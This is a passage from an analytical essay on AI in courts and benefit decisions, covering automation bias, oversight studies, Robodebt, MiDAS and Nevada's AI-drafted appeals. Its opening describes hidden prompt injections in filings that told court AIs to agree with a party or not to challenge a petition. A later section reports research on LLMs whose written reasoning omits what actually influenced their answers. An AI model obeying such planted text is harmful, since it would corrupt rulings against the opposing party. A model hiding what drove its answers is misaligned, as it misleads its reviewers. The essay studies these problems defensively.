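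Similar text has since appeared in court filings. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit against a medical company, hid instructions in a filing telling any AI that read it to agree with him. According to Alston & Bird, he was trying to revive a motion the court had already denied, in effect a secret appeal. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a person at the court noticed the text and that the court used no AI to process documents. In August 2026, Judge Walter Spader Jr. still called it "serious litigation abuse" and withdrew Elliott's right to file electronically. *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (SC Media, 2026) describes this as probably the first American sanction of its kind.

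The judge objected to the secrecy, not the use of AI. He thought honest use of AI could help people who cannot afford a lawyer, but that anything meant to influence a decision must be on the record, where the other side can answer it. He compared the hidden text to an automated agent secretly communicating with a juror. Elliott told Koebler he had been conducting an "audit" of the court's systems.

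By this reasoning, lawyers can openly write for a machine. Cain, Spence and colleagues expect lawyers to structure submissions so that AI systems summarise them accurately. Opponents can read such a submission and respond to it.

In Brazil, the courts' own AI has detected some attempts to manipulate it with hidden instructions. A labour court in Pará fined two lawyers in May 2026 for targeting its AI system, Galileu, in this way, according to the OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026). *Prompt Injection in a Brazilian Courtroom* reports that Galileu flagged the text and that the fine was 10 per cent of the value of the claim. A court in Bahia sanctioned another lawyer in July after Galileu detected a prompt injection attempt (OECD, *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System*, 2026).

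A technical note from CIJMG (2026), a research centre of the Minas Gerais courts, classes such text as deliberate procedural fraud. It adds that the best protection is a judge who uses AI cautiously and stays in control throughout. In June, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Nota Técnica n. 2635739* (2026) proposed measures for courts across Brazil to prevent, detect and respond to these attempts.

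According to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), the text in Pará told the AI to review the petition but not to challenge it. That instruction would suit an AI writing the opponent's defence at least as well as one assisting a judge, so planted text could also harm people who rely on an advocate model. A dishonest company could hide text in a refusal letter to discourage a customer's chatbot from suggesting an appeal, and most customers would have nobody to check the letter for them.

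None of these reports describes a ruling that hidden text changed. But they cover only attempts that someone caught, and a successful one might leave no trace in the ruling. To find planted text, a party has to compare what software reads in a document with what a person sees. Holland & Hart advises litigators to check their own filings as well as their opponents', which seems sensible because someone could copy a template without knowing it contained hidden text. That person would not have committed fraud, but the other side should still get a new decision based on the visible text.

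### One supplier for the parties and the tribunal

One company's model may serve the claimant, the respondent and the tribunal in the same case. Above the Law (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters sells its legal AI tool, CoCounsel, to law firms and in-house lawyers. The company also markets it to judges for reviewing briefs, comparing arguments and preparing case memos. Different products can also run on the same model, so the parties may not know that they share a supplier.

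Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) refers to abundant anecdotal evidence that parties and arbitrators both use AI, often without disclosing it. In some disputes, a party and the arbitrator have therefore probably already used the same model. No published study has measured whether this changed the results. The reasons for concern are self-preference and correlated errors.

To test for hidden influence, an investigator would need to know which model and version each participant used, and then rerun the case with an unrelated arbiter. If the result kept changing across repeated runs, the investigator would also have to vary the advocate, because the new arbiter might judge the case differently for other reasons.

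A supplier that passes information between its customers creates a more serious problem. If it let the arbiter see a party's private drafts, the other side would have a strong objection even if the model showed no bias. Competition law draws a similar distinction. According to Keppo and colleagues, the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which supplies pricing software to landlords, targeted information sharing.

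### Conflict-of-interest rules for people and models

The International Bar Association's guidelines sort relationships into coloured lists. An arbitrator must disclose anything that might give the parties doubts, and must also disclose when unsure whether disclosure is required. The last column shows what may be the closest equivalent for a model.

| Human relationship | List | Consequence | Closest equivalent for a model |
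|---|---|---|---|
| The arbitrator has a significant financial interest in a party | Non-waivable red | Cannot serve, even with consent | The model's developer is a party |
| The arbitrator works at the same law firm as a party's lawyer | Waivable red | Needs everyone's informed, express consent | One company operates both the advocate and the arbiter |
| The arbitrator shares barristers' chambers with a party's lawyer | Orange | Must disclose; parties have 30 days to object | Separate operators use the same company's model |
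| The arbitrator once published a general opinion on the legal issue | Green | No duty to disclose | Both models learned from the same legal texts |

An advocate and an arbiter built on the same base model seem more like barristers in the same chambers than lawyers at the same firm, because barristers in chambers share premises and staff but work independently. The orange list also covers an arbitrator whom the same law firm has appointed more than three times in three years. A company that specified one arbiter model in all its customer contracts could exceed that limit within a morning.

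The guidelines hold secretaries and assistants to the same duty of independence as arbitrators. An LLM that summarises evidence and drafts an award does an assistant's work, which is a good reason to extend the rules to LLMs. Another reason is that the choice of model can affect who wins. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* describes a test on 99 disputes between a cryptocurrency exchange and its customers. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three disputes and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. Replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 changed 11 results, ten of them in the exchange's favour.

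The researchers, who run the dispute platform Kleros, propose lists of approved models, disclosure of the model and version, a procedure for challenging them, and panels of several models. A panel would be less useful than it sounds if its models tended to make the same errors. The test shows why a customer would want to know who chose the model, though it doesn't reveal which rulings were right. Alvarez & Marsal (2026) goes further and wants institutions to require disclosure of the AI's role and dataset, which the parties could not waive.

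In *Where is the Line?* (2026), Rodríguez, an arbitration lawyer, argues against a general duty for arbitrators to disclose their use of AI. AI ranges from spellcheckers to LLMs, so disclosing every tool would be a heavy burden, and using AI does not by itself make an arbitrator partial. He would also not require disclosure if the arbitrator decides the case and AI writes only a supervised first draft, unless the parties agreed otherwise. He considers a decision made by AI to be a breach of the arbitrator's mandate, which disclosure cannot cure.

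He is right about spellcheckers. But his argument concerns AI use "without additional context", and a supplier that also serves one of the parties is additional context. The comparison with secretaries also weakens his argument, because secretaries must be independent even if they only do mechanical work.

Disclosure has another drawback. A party that knows the exact arbiter model can test arguments on a copy until one wins, and an insurer can afford far more tests than a policyholder. Tribunals could reduce this advantage by naming the supplier at the start and the exact version only after the final submissions, with time to object before the ruling.

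A workable rule would cover any AI that weighs the arguments, summarises the evidence or drafts the reasons. It would require the tribunal to disclose the AI's supplier and version, who chose them, and any business or data-sharing relationship between the supplier and a party. Each party would have to disclose the same about its advocate model, because the tribunal cannot otherwise know whether that model and its own AI share a supplier. The guidelines already require parties to tell the tribunal who their lawyers are and any connection those lawyers have to the arbitrator.

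## Experiments on human reviewers and on how people judge machine rulings

Under disclosure rules, Ms Pritchard could learn that an LLM drafted her reply, but correcting the debt would still depend on the official who reads the draft. In the two-tier model of appeals, a human reviewer who upheld more than about one ruling in nine without checking it did worse than a similar machine. It therefore matters how often people notice a machine's mistakes.

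### Caseworkers with a chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles on the rules of SNAP, the American food benefit. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance so that the chatbots' accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 per cent.

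The control group got 49 per cent of the questions right. Caseworkers whose chatbots were right at least 96 per cent of the time scored 76 per cent, and those with the least accurate chatbots scored 57 per cent. On the questions the control group found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Many caseworkers must have given up an answer they would have got right alone.

The caseworkers also rejected correct suggestions. On the hardest questions, those who saw only correct suggestions scored 65 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the control group, but they would have scored 100 per cent by agreeing every time. If people like these had the final say over a very accurate arbiter model, they would introduce more errors than they removed.

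The caseworkers help people apply for benefits and do not decide claims, and Gosciak and colleagues asked them not to look anything up. An official who can consult the rules should do better. But 37 per cent of the caseworkers failed an attention check, which the researchers think reflects the competing demands of the job, and officials in a benefits office also face many competing demands.

Rejecting good advice seems to be common. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The percentages appear to count every trial, including those with good advice, so they understate how often people follow wrong advice when they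 receive it.

Many agencies would like to send a person only the cases on which the machine has low confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 such questions, 76 of which the model had got wrong. One form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. When people saw the model's outputs directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. An agency that includes the machine's answer when it refers doubtful cases to a person may therefore lose much of the benefit of human review.

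### Judges and risk scores

Judges seem harder to sway. American courts have long used scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed the research and found that these scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Judges often overrode them, and in one study the scores lost influence over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of over-reliance and think this should calm fears of automation bias in the courts.

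The best single piece of evidence is the first randomised trial in a court, which had a sample of 1,891. The judge saw a risk assessment in some cases but not in others, and followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. The rates of wrong predictions about reoffending did not differ significantly between the two groups of cases. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) points out that the trial covered only one judge, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

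Overriding a machine's advice does not always improve the decision. In Virginia, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. A study of 62 bail judges found that some outperformed the algorithm, and that these judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misbehavior before trial.

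These results may not carry over to AI-drafted rulings. A risk score gives the judge one number to weigh, and the judge still has to decide and give reasons. A draft ruling already contains a decision and reasons, so an official who agrees only has to sign it. Disagreeing means writing a new ruling, perhaps with eighty more drafts in the queue. No trial in the review tests that situation.

### Green's critique of human oversight

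In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that most people cannot provide the oversight they require. He cites evidence that people, including experts, defer to automated systems and scrutinise less. When people do depart from the algorithm, they usually do so in the wrong cases, and they can introduce inconsistency and racial bias.

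Green also argues that if oversight does not work, requiring it makes a flawed tool look safe and lets an agency adopt software it could not otherwise defend. The official who signed off on the decision then takes the blame for the software's errors. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that their proposed oversight works, with public review before adoption.

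Ms Pritchard's agency could produce such evidence fairly cheaply by slipping 50 drafts with known errors into the officials' queue over a month and counting how many they signed. If the officials signed 40 of them, nobody should call the process human review.

Green's pessimism about discretion rests heavily on studies of predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend next year, where the reviewer cannot look up the right answer. An official can check other questions against records, such as whether an employer filed the same wages twice.

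### When review works

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in American child protection, with a sample of 4,681. It went much better than Green's account would suggest. Teams of about five social workers had a few minutes to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly chosen families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the child's risk of going into foster care. They did so in at least 73 per cent of those decisions.

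Children in the group with the tool had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply follow the score, and their notes suggest that it freed them from searching through old records and that they spent the time on things it left out, such as a recent change in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because the law did not allow them to let the algorithm decide any cases by itself.

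The social workers had full authority to ignore the score, and they knew what the caller had just reported, which was not in the algorithm's data. The official in Ms Pritchard's case had the authority but no extra information, because the draft, the notice and the payroll total all came from the same records. A phone call to her employer would have given the official information that the software didn't have.

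Staff can sometimes spot a bad score without being told. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced wrong scores. Call screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The paper also cites research showing that complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance, and that people relied on the machine less when they had to answer to others for their decisions.

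Giving reviewers enough time is the condition agencies will find hardest to meet. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, attorneys at the Los Angeles court have an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a debt case, and a typical file is about 55 pages long. Research assistants who followed detailed guidelines needed 14 minutes.

The researchers built an AI assistant for this work and tested it on 66 law students. For each requirement, it gave a recommendation with highlighted quotations from the case file. Students with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster. On requirements that took a lot of searching, it cut errors by up to 62 per cent. The students had more time than court staff do, so the researchers expect that the test understated the assistant's benefits. The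 extra time could also have made the students check the quotations more carefully.

It may also help if reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's answer. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on designs that make people stop and think, including one in which people gave their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. People liked the most effective designs least, so an agency that let its officials choose their software would probably not end up with those. The Quebec judges' checklist sets out the same order of work, but relies on the judge to follow it.

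### Explanations for and against

Sekwenz and colleagues tested whether a different kind of explanation helps people catch an AI's mistakes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users report illegal content and give reasons. The researchers built a mock social media feed and recruited 450 people in Germany. Each person saw 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to pick the provision of German criminal law that applied and explain why.

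A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third had a conventional assistant, which highlighted one provision and gave a short rationale. The last third had an assistant that gave arguments for and against several provisions without selecting one. Both assistants were right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. When the second assistant was wrong, it gave stronger arguments for the wrong provision.

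| | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point difference in the first row is very unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit was greatest when the AI suggested a provision close to the right one, which was also the mistake that misled people most. When the suggestion was unrelated to the post, fewer people in each group were misled by it.

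The 4.7-point difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. If it is real, these figures imply that arguments for and against lead to more correct decisions overall when the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven, and that a single suggestion leads to more when the AI is wrong less often. An agency with an accurate arbiter model might therefore prefer single suggestions, but reviewers would then be less likely to notice when the model wrongs someone.

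People in the third group chose better, but two trained coders who rated the participants' written reasons found no reliable difference between any of the groups. A complaints body that judged its reviewers by the quality of their written reasons would have missed the improvement. The effect on trained officials could be smaller, because the participants were lay people reporting posts and had a short list of provisions to choose from.

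Another option is to leave out the machine's conclusion. In a fact-checking experiment, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that the forms of help that improved people's accuracy most when the model was right also reduced it most when the model was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. Showing people only the evidence the model had found avoided this. Their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent on claims the model had judged correctly, and did not fall on the others. Under this approach, Ms Pritchard's official would receive the payroll entries with the relevant lines marked, but would not see a draft until after making a decision.

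More text from an LLM does not by itself help people judge an AI's recommendations. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and reoffending with the help of an AI's recommendation and LLM-written analyses of each case. They relied significantly less on wrong recommendations when an algorithm chose which analyses to show them than when they got the analyses in other ways.

### Counterfactual explanations

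The person affected, by contrast, needs an explanation to find something to challenge. In 2018, partly with the GDPR in mind, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change in the facts that would have led to a different decision. These explanations do not require anyone to describe how the system works inside.

Suppose Ms Pritchard earns £1,000 a month, and her benefit falls by 80p for every pound she earns. She declared £12,000 for the year. Because her employer filed four months twice, the payroll records show £16,000. The software calculates the debt as:

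0.8 × (£16,000 − £12,000) = £3,200

To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for a set of changed facts, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the decision the system would make on the changed facts, and y′ is the result the person wants, in this case a debt of zero. The term d(x, x′) measures how far the changed facts are from the real ones. The weight λ sets how much reaching the wanted result counts in the search, and the computer raises it until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

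One solution is that Ms Pritchard would owe nothing if the payroll records showed £4,000 less. This is a very good clue because £4,000 is exactly four months of her wages. A second solution is that she would owe nothing if she had declared £4,000 more. Both are true and involve a change of the same size, so the formula doesn't rank one above the other. The first gives her a reason to check the payroll file, while the second implies that she under-reported. She should get both, because if the agency may choose one, it can choose the one that protects its decision.

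Counterfactuals are valuable because someone can test them by rerunning the case. An LLM that drafts rulings can produce a sentence beginning "if you had sent payslips", but that sentence is an untested prediction of the LLM's own behaviour until someone reruns the case with payslips.

### Whether an LLM's reasons are the real ones

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* cites Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that an LLM's explanation can be unfaithful, meaning it does not describe what produced the answer. In one experiment, the first option was correct in every worked example. The models started choosing the first option, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned this pattern.

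Newer "reasoning" models write out their thinking before they answer, but this written reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and in DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent of the time. Better models have replaced both, so the percentages are probably out of date, but an agency could use the same method to test the model it uses now.

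Work on legal questions suggests the same. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that a model can write respectable reasons for opposite results in the same appeal. The order of the parties may also affect who wins, though a ruling would be unlikely to give this as the reason.

Unfaithful reasons are still useful because the reviewer can look up a rule or payroll entry that the draft cites, and will sometimes find that it does not support the decision. But the reviewer cannot infer from sound reasons that the model weighed the case soundly. It is probably safest to read the draft as a letter from the agency's own lawyer, who may argue well but was always going to argue for the agency.

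### How people rate the fairness of machine rulings

People may still reject an accurate system if they think it is unfair, and research on courts suggests that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested how Americans view human and AI judges. Participants read about John Smith, who sought a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and always lost. The stories differed in whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether he had a hearing and whether anyone could follow how the decision was made.

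Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The first study had 1,710 participants and used all three stories. The second had 5,086 and used only the bail story. The table shows how much each feature changed the average rating.

| Feature | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Intelligible decision | +0.31 | +0.30 |

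In the bail study, a hearing and an intelligible decision together raised ratings by almost exactly as much as the use of an algorithm lowered them, so people rated an AI judge with both about as highly as a human judge with neither. This was true even though John's hearing before the algorithm meant talking to a computer that transcribed his speech. A human judge who offered both still rated higher, but few people with a £3,200 benefit debt get such a judge at the first stage.

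Here, "intelligible" meant that John could follow a flowchart, see how much each factor counted and work out what would have happened if one had been different. An LLM's written reasons do not meet that standard. They might still raise the ratings, since *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2026) found that giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer if the reasons were individualized enough. LLMs are very good at writing individualized reasons, whether or not those reasons are faithful to how the decision was made.

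Adding a human has an even stronger effect. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 7,651 participants. They added a human judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. This removed the fairness gap overall, even when the human barely looked at the case. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated mixed human–AI decisions much like human ones.

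Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight leads people to accept a defective system. Their data, which Green did not have in 2021, support the second half of Green's argument. An agency could regain all the lost perceived fairness by having an official sign every draft unread, but this would not correct any wrong debts.

A simpler reason that ratings are weak evidence of accuracy is that raters seldom know whether the decision was right. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia told participants that the human and the algorithm were both highly accurate. Participants still tended to think the human more accurate and more thorough, and an exploratory analysis suggests that these beliefs explained more of the gap in ratings than the feeling that the human understood the party or let him speak. So the ratings partly reflected guesses about accuracy that participants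 could not check.

People with something at stake judge differently again. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), a study of decisions that redistributed money, more than 60 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a human as the decision-maker, but participants rated the humans' decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and their ideas of fairness. A claimant will probably be content if the agency cancels a debt by mistake, and probably not if it correctly demands repayment. To find out how many of its debts are wrong, the agency would therefore have to take a random sample, ask for the payslips and redo the sums.

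## Automated government decisions and what happened when people appealed

Ms Pritchard's duplicated wages resemble a fault that an employee of Centrelink, Australia's national benefits service, reported in January 2017. The employee warned that Centrelink's automated debt system sometimes counted income twice because it had misidentified people's employers. The employee also said that officers could not check the results against evidence people had already supplied, according to the official findings in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

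The system, Robodebt, ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It used no LLM and relied mainly on one simple calculation. But much more is known about what appeals achieved under Robodebt than under any system that uses generative AI, because the courts and a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, have examined Robodebt closely.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, and claimants reported their earnings every fortnight. The tax office had only the total an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with the person's own reports.

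Deanna Amato, whose court case eventually ended the scheme, had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year and then claimed a student benefit. Suppose a student like her earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then received the benefit and earned nothing for the next 13. To simplify the rules, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$400 a fortnight. She owes nothing, because she had no earnings while on the benefit.

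Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, which puts her income at A$1,000 in each. The alleged overpayment is:

13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$400) = A$3,900

The department also charged a 10 per cent penalty, which brought the debt to A$4,290. Yet the tax office's total and all of her reports were correct.

Averaging could also miss a real overpayment. Suppose someone received the benefit all year, earned A$800 a fortnight for half of it and declared nothing. The true overpayment is 13 × 0.5 × (A$800 − A$400), or A$2,600. Averaged over the year, the income is A$400 a fortnight, just low enough for the system to find no debt.

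The method could work only for people with steady earnings, and few claimants had them. In his analysis for the royal commission, summarised on Austaxpolicy, Peter Whiteford found that among people with earnings, fewer than 3 per cent of those on youth payments and about 5 per cent of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year.

People first received a letter saying that the tax office's figures differed from theirs and asking them to confirm or update their income. If they did not reply, or their evidence did not satisfy the department, it sent a second letter demanding the money and mentioning the right to a review. Some had to find payslips from five years earlier. Before Robodebt, officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year and could ask employers for information. The new scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments and left people to disprove them.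 The royal commission found that the pilot's results were a clear warning, because they implied that 60 per cent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

### The defeats that the department did not appeal

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its first tier heard these cases in private, usually without the department present, and did not publish its decisions. Between 2016 and 2022, 431 first-tier decisions questioned the legal basis for averaging and about 114 accepted its use, so about four in five questioned it. The judge who then led the tribunal gave these figures in a speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024).

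One of the 431 came from Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal. In March 2017 he held that averaging could not prove a debt and was unlawful. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to answer specific legal questions. The department did not attend, and its written answer did not address whether averaging was lawful. It did not appeal, and it did not tell the tribunal about Carney's decision in later cases, though Kyrou says it should have.

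The department justified continuing to use averaging by pointing out that some tribunal members still accepted it. In May 2018, department staff recommended against appealing another loss, warning that an appeal would put the method "squarely into the public arena". An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would usually have led to a published decision, and a further appeal to a court could have produced a binding one. But a claimant whose debt the tribunal had just cancelled had no reason to appeal.

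Shavell's theory of appeals depends on losing parties bringing errors to a higher tribunal. Here the department lost, and appealing would have put the whole scheme at risk.

The department also failed to learn from the decisions it received. According to The New Daily (2023), the manager of its appeals branch told the royal commission that she had not read a key ruling. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person.

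A complaint could also succeed without changing the method. If the student in the example found her payslips, the department could recalculate her debt without anyone deciding whether averaging was lawful. The department claimed unlawful debts from about 433,000 people, roughly 800 people for every tribunal decision that dealt with averaging.

The scheme ended only after Amato took her case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that her debt was invalid. That was more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling. By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and recovered about A$751 million, according to Justice Murphy in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). He counted about 29 tribunal decisions against averaging by the end of May 2017. In his view, the government could have avoided the resulting hardship by following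 those decisions or appealing them so that a court could settle the question.

His judgment approved a A$112 million settlement of a class action, on top of refunds. The royal commission later published documents supporting a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) set aside the earlier settlement in June 2026 and approved a new one with A$475 million in further compensation. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

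### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide who qualified for benefits and who had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015 it ran without human backup and judged claims from as far back as 2007, according to Government Technology.

Claimants described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit that reached an appeals court in 2019. MiDAS compared their reports with employers' records and sometimes spread wages evenly over a period, much as Robodebt did. If the figures differed, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. People who did not answer within ten days could automatically be judged to have committed fraud and charged a penalty of four times the overpayment.

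In April 2016, the state auditor found that the agency had not given accused people adequate notice, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). The auditor also told the agency to explain better why it was accusing people (FOX 17, 2016). When people did appeal, the fraud finding was upheld in only 8 per cent of appeals.

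The agency eventually reviewed some of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged as fraud and found that 93 per cent of the reviewed cases had been wrongly flagged, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). This is almost the same as the 92 per cent of appeals that succeeded. People who missed the deadline were therefore probably as likely to be innocent as those who appealed, and the agency had no good reason to treat their silence as a sign of guilt.

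The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency acknowledged that its system had falsely accused about 20,000 people while running without human backup. It then reviewed about 28,000 more cases in which a person had played some part. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 it had reversed 47.5 per cent of the cases it had reviewed that year. Even when a person had been involved, then, a finding was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Human involvement may have halved the error rate, but staff may also have handled different kinds of cases.

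The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished the review in August 2017, almost four years after MiDAS began deciding cases alone. It was then refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

In 2025, an error with Michigan's benefits system caused Marie Noon to lose her Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, although she was eligible. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports that the state took months to reverse the decision. Noon used to manage a bank and is good with technology, but she wanted to give up several times.

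### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents' appeals did reach a court that could set a precedent, but for years its precedent favoured the tax authority. The authority paid an allowance in advance, and parents paid the rest of the childcare bill. If parents could not prove they had paid their whole share, the authority reclaimed the entire allowance for the year.

Suppose childcare costs €10,000 and the allowance covers 80 per cent of it. The parents receive €8,000 and must pay the other €2,000 themselves, but they can prove only €1,500 of that. A proportionate calculation would give them 80 per cent of the €9,500 they can account for, or €7,600, so they would repay €400. Under the all-or-nothing reading, they had to repay all €8,000.

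From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff examined those with high scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor and that staff were given no reason for an application's high score. Parents, too, were often asked for evidence without being told clearly what was missing.

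The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, held that the law did not allow the authority to reclaim less, and the lower courts mostly followed it. A parent with a good lawyer and a sympathetic judge could still lose, because the judge was applying the law as the highest court had stated it. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position, although Parliament had not changed the relevant law. It held that the authority could set the allowance in proportion to what parents had paid, and could take their circumstances into account when reclaiming money.

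A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) that the administrative courts had for years helped keep the harsh practice in place. The government resigned in January 2021. The scandal had affected tens of thousands of parents.

In the two-tier model of appeals, a reviewer might share the first decision-maker's mistakes by accident, but in the Dutch cases lower courts had to repeat the mistake because the legal hierarchy bound them to the highest court's position. Until that court was willing to reconsider, more appeals on the same argument would only have produced more rulings for the authority.

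### Nevada's AI-drafted appeal decisions

Nevada is using generative AI in the appeal itself. When someone appeals a decision on unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The state's employment department hired Google to build a tool that reads the hearing transcript, the documents and the law, and drafts the ruling. The department had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals when it planned the project, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*.

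Accounts of its progress conflict. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, described the tool as if referees already used it. He said the AI took two minutes to produce a decision and the referee spent another three to five checking it. In an award entry that September, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), Nevada DETR claimed that it had cut the time to a decision by up to 75 per cent and made decisions more consistent.

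But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the department would start using the tool "in the coming weeks", after a delay caused by disappointing accuracy. In tests on old appeals, the tool had sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said it had fixed both problems. This account is more believable than the award entry, because agencies rarely invent delays to their own projects. The 2025 figures probably came from tests or limited trials. The backlog had also shrunk by then, apparently without much help from the tool.

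An opinion column in the same newspaper, *Wrong answers, faster*, describes the tool as already rolled out. Neither article gives an error rate for live appeals, so it is too early to say whether the tool works.

The main safeguard is that a referee must approve every ruling. The referee is much better placed to do this than the official who signed Ms Pritchard's reply, because they have heard the witnesses and can notice if the draft misrepresents them. The department now expects the check to take 10 to 30 minutes, not the three to five that Stanfield described. That might be enough for a simple case, but hearings can last five hours, and automation bias could make a fluent draft hard to reject. Fortune (2024) reports that Google is not allowed to see personal information in the appeals or use the data to train its model for other purposes. AI can be used without claimants' consent, and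 the column says they cannot opt out.

The contract requires the tool's decisions to be correct 90 per cent of the time, as judged by state workers. At exactly that rate, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong. If referees caught half of those errors, 50 people would receive a wrong ruling. That could be better or worse than the old process, depending on how often referees make mistakes on their own. The department's public accounts don't include that figure, but the department could find out by having a second referee decide a sample of cases without seeing the draft.

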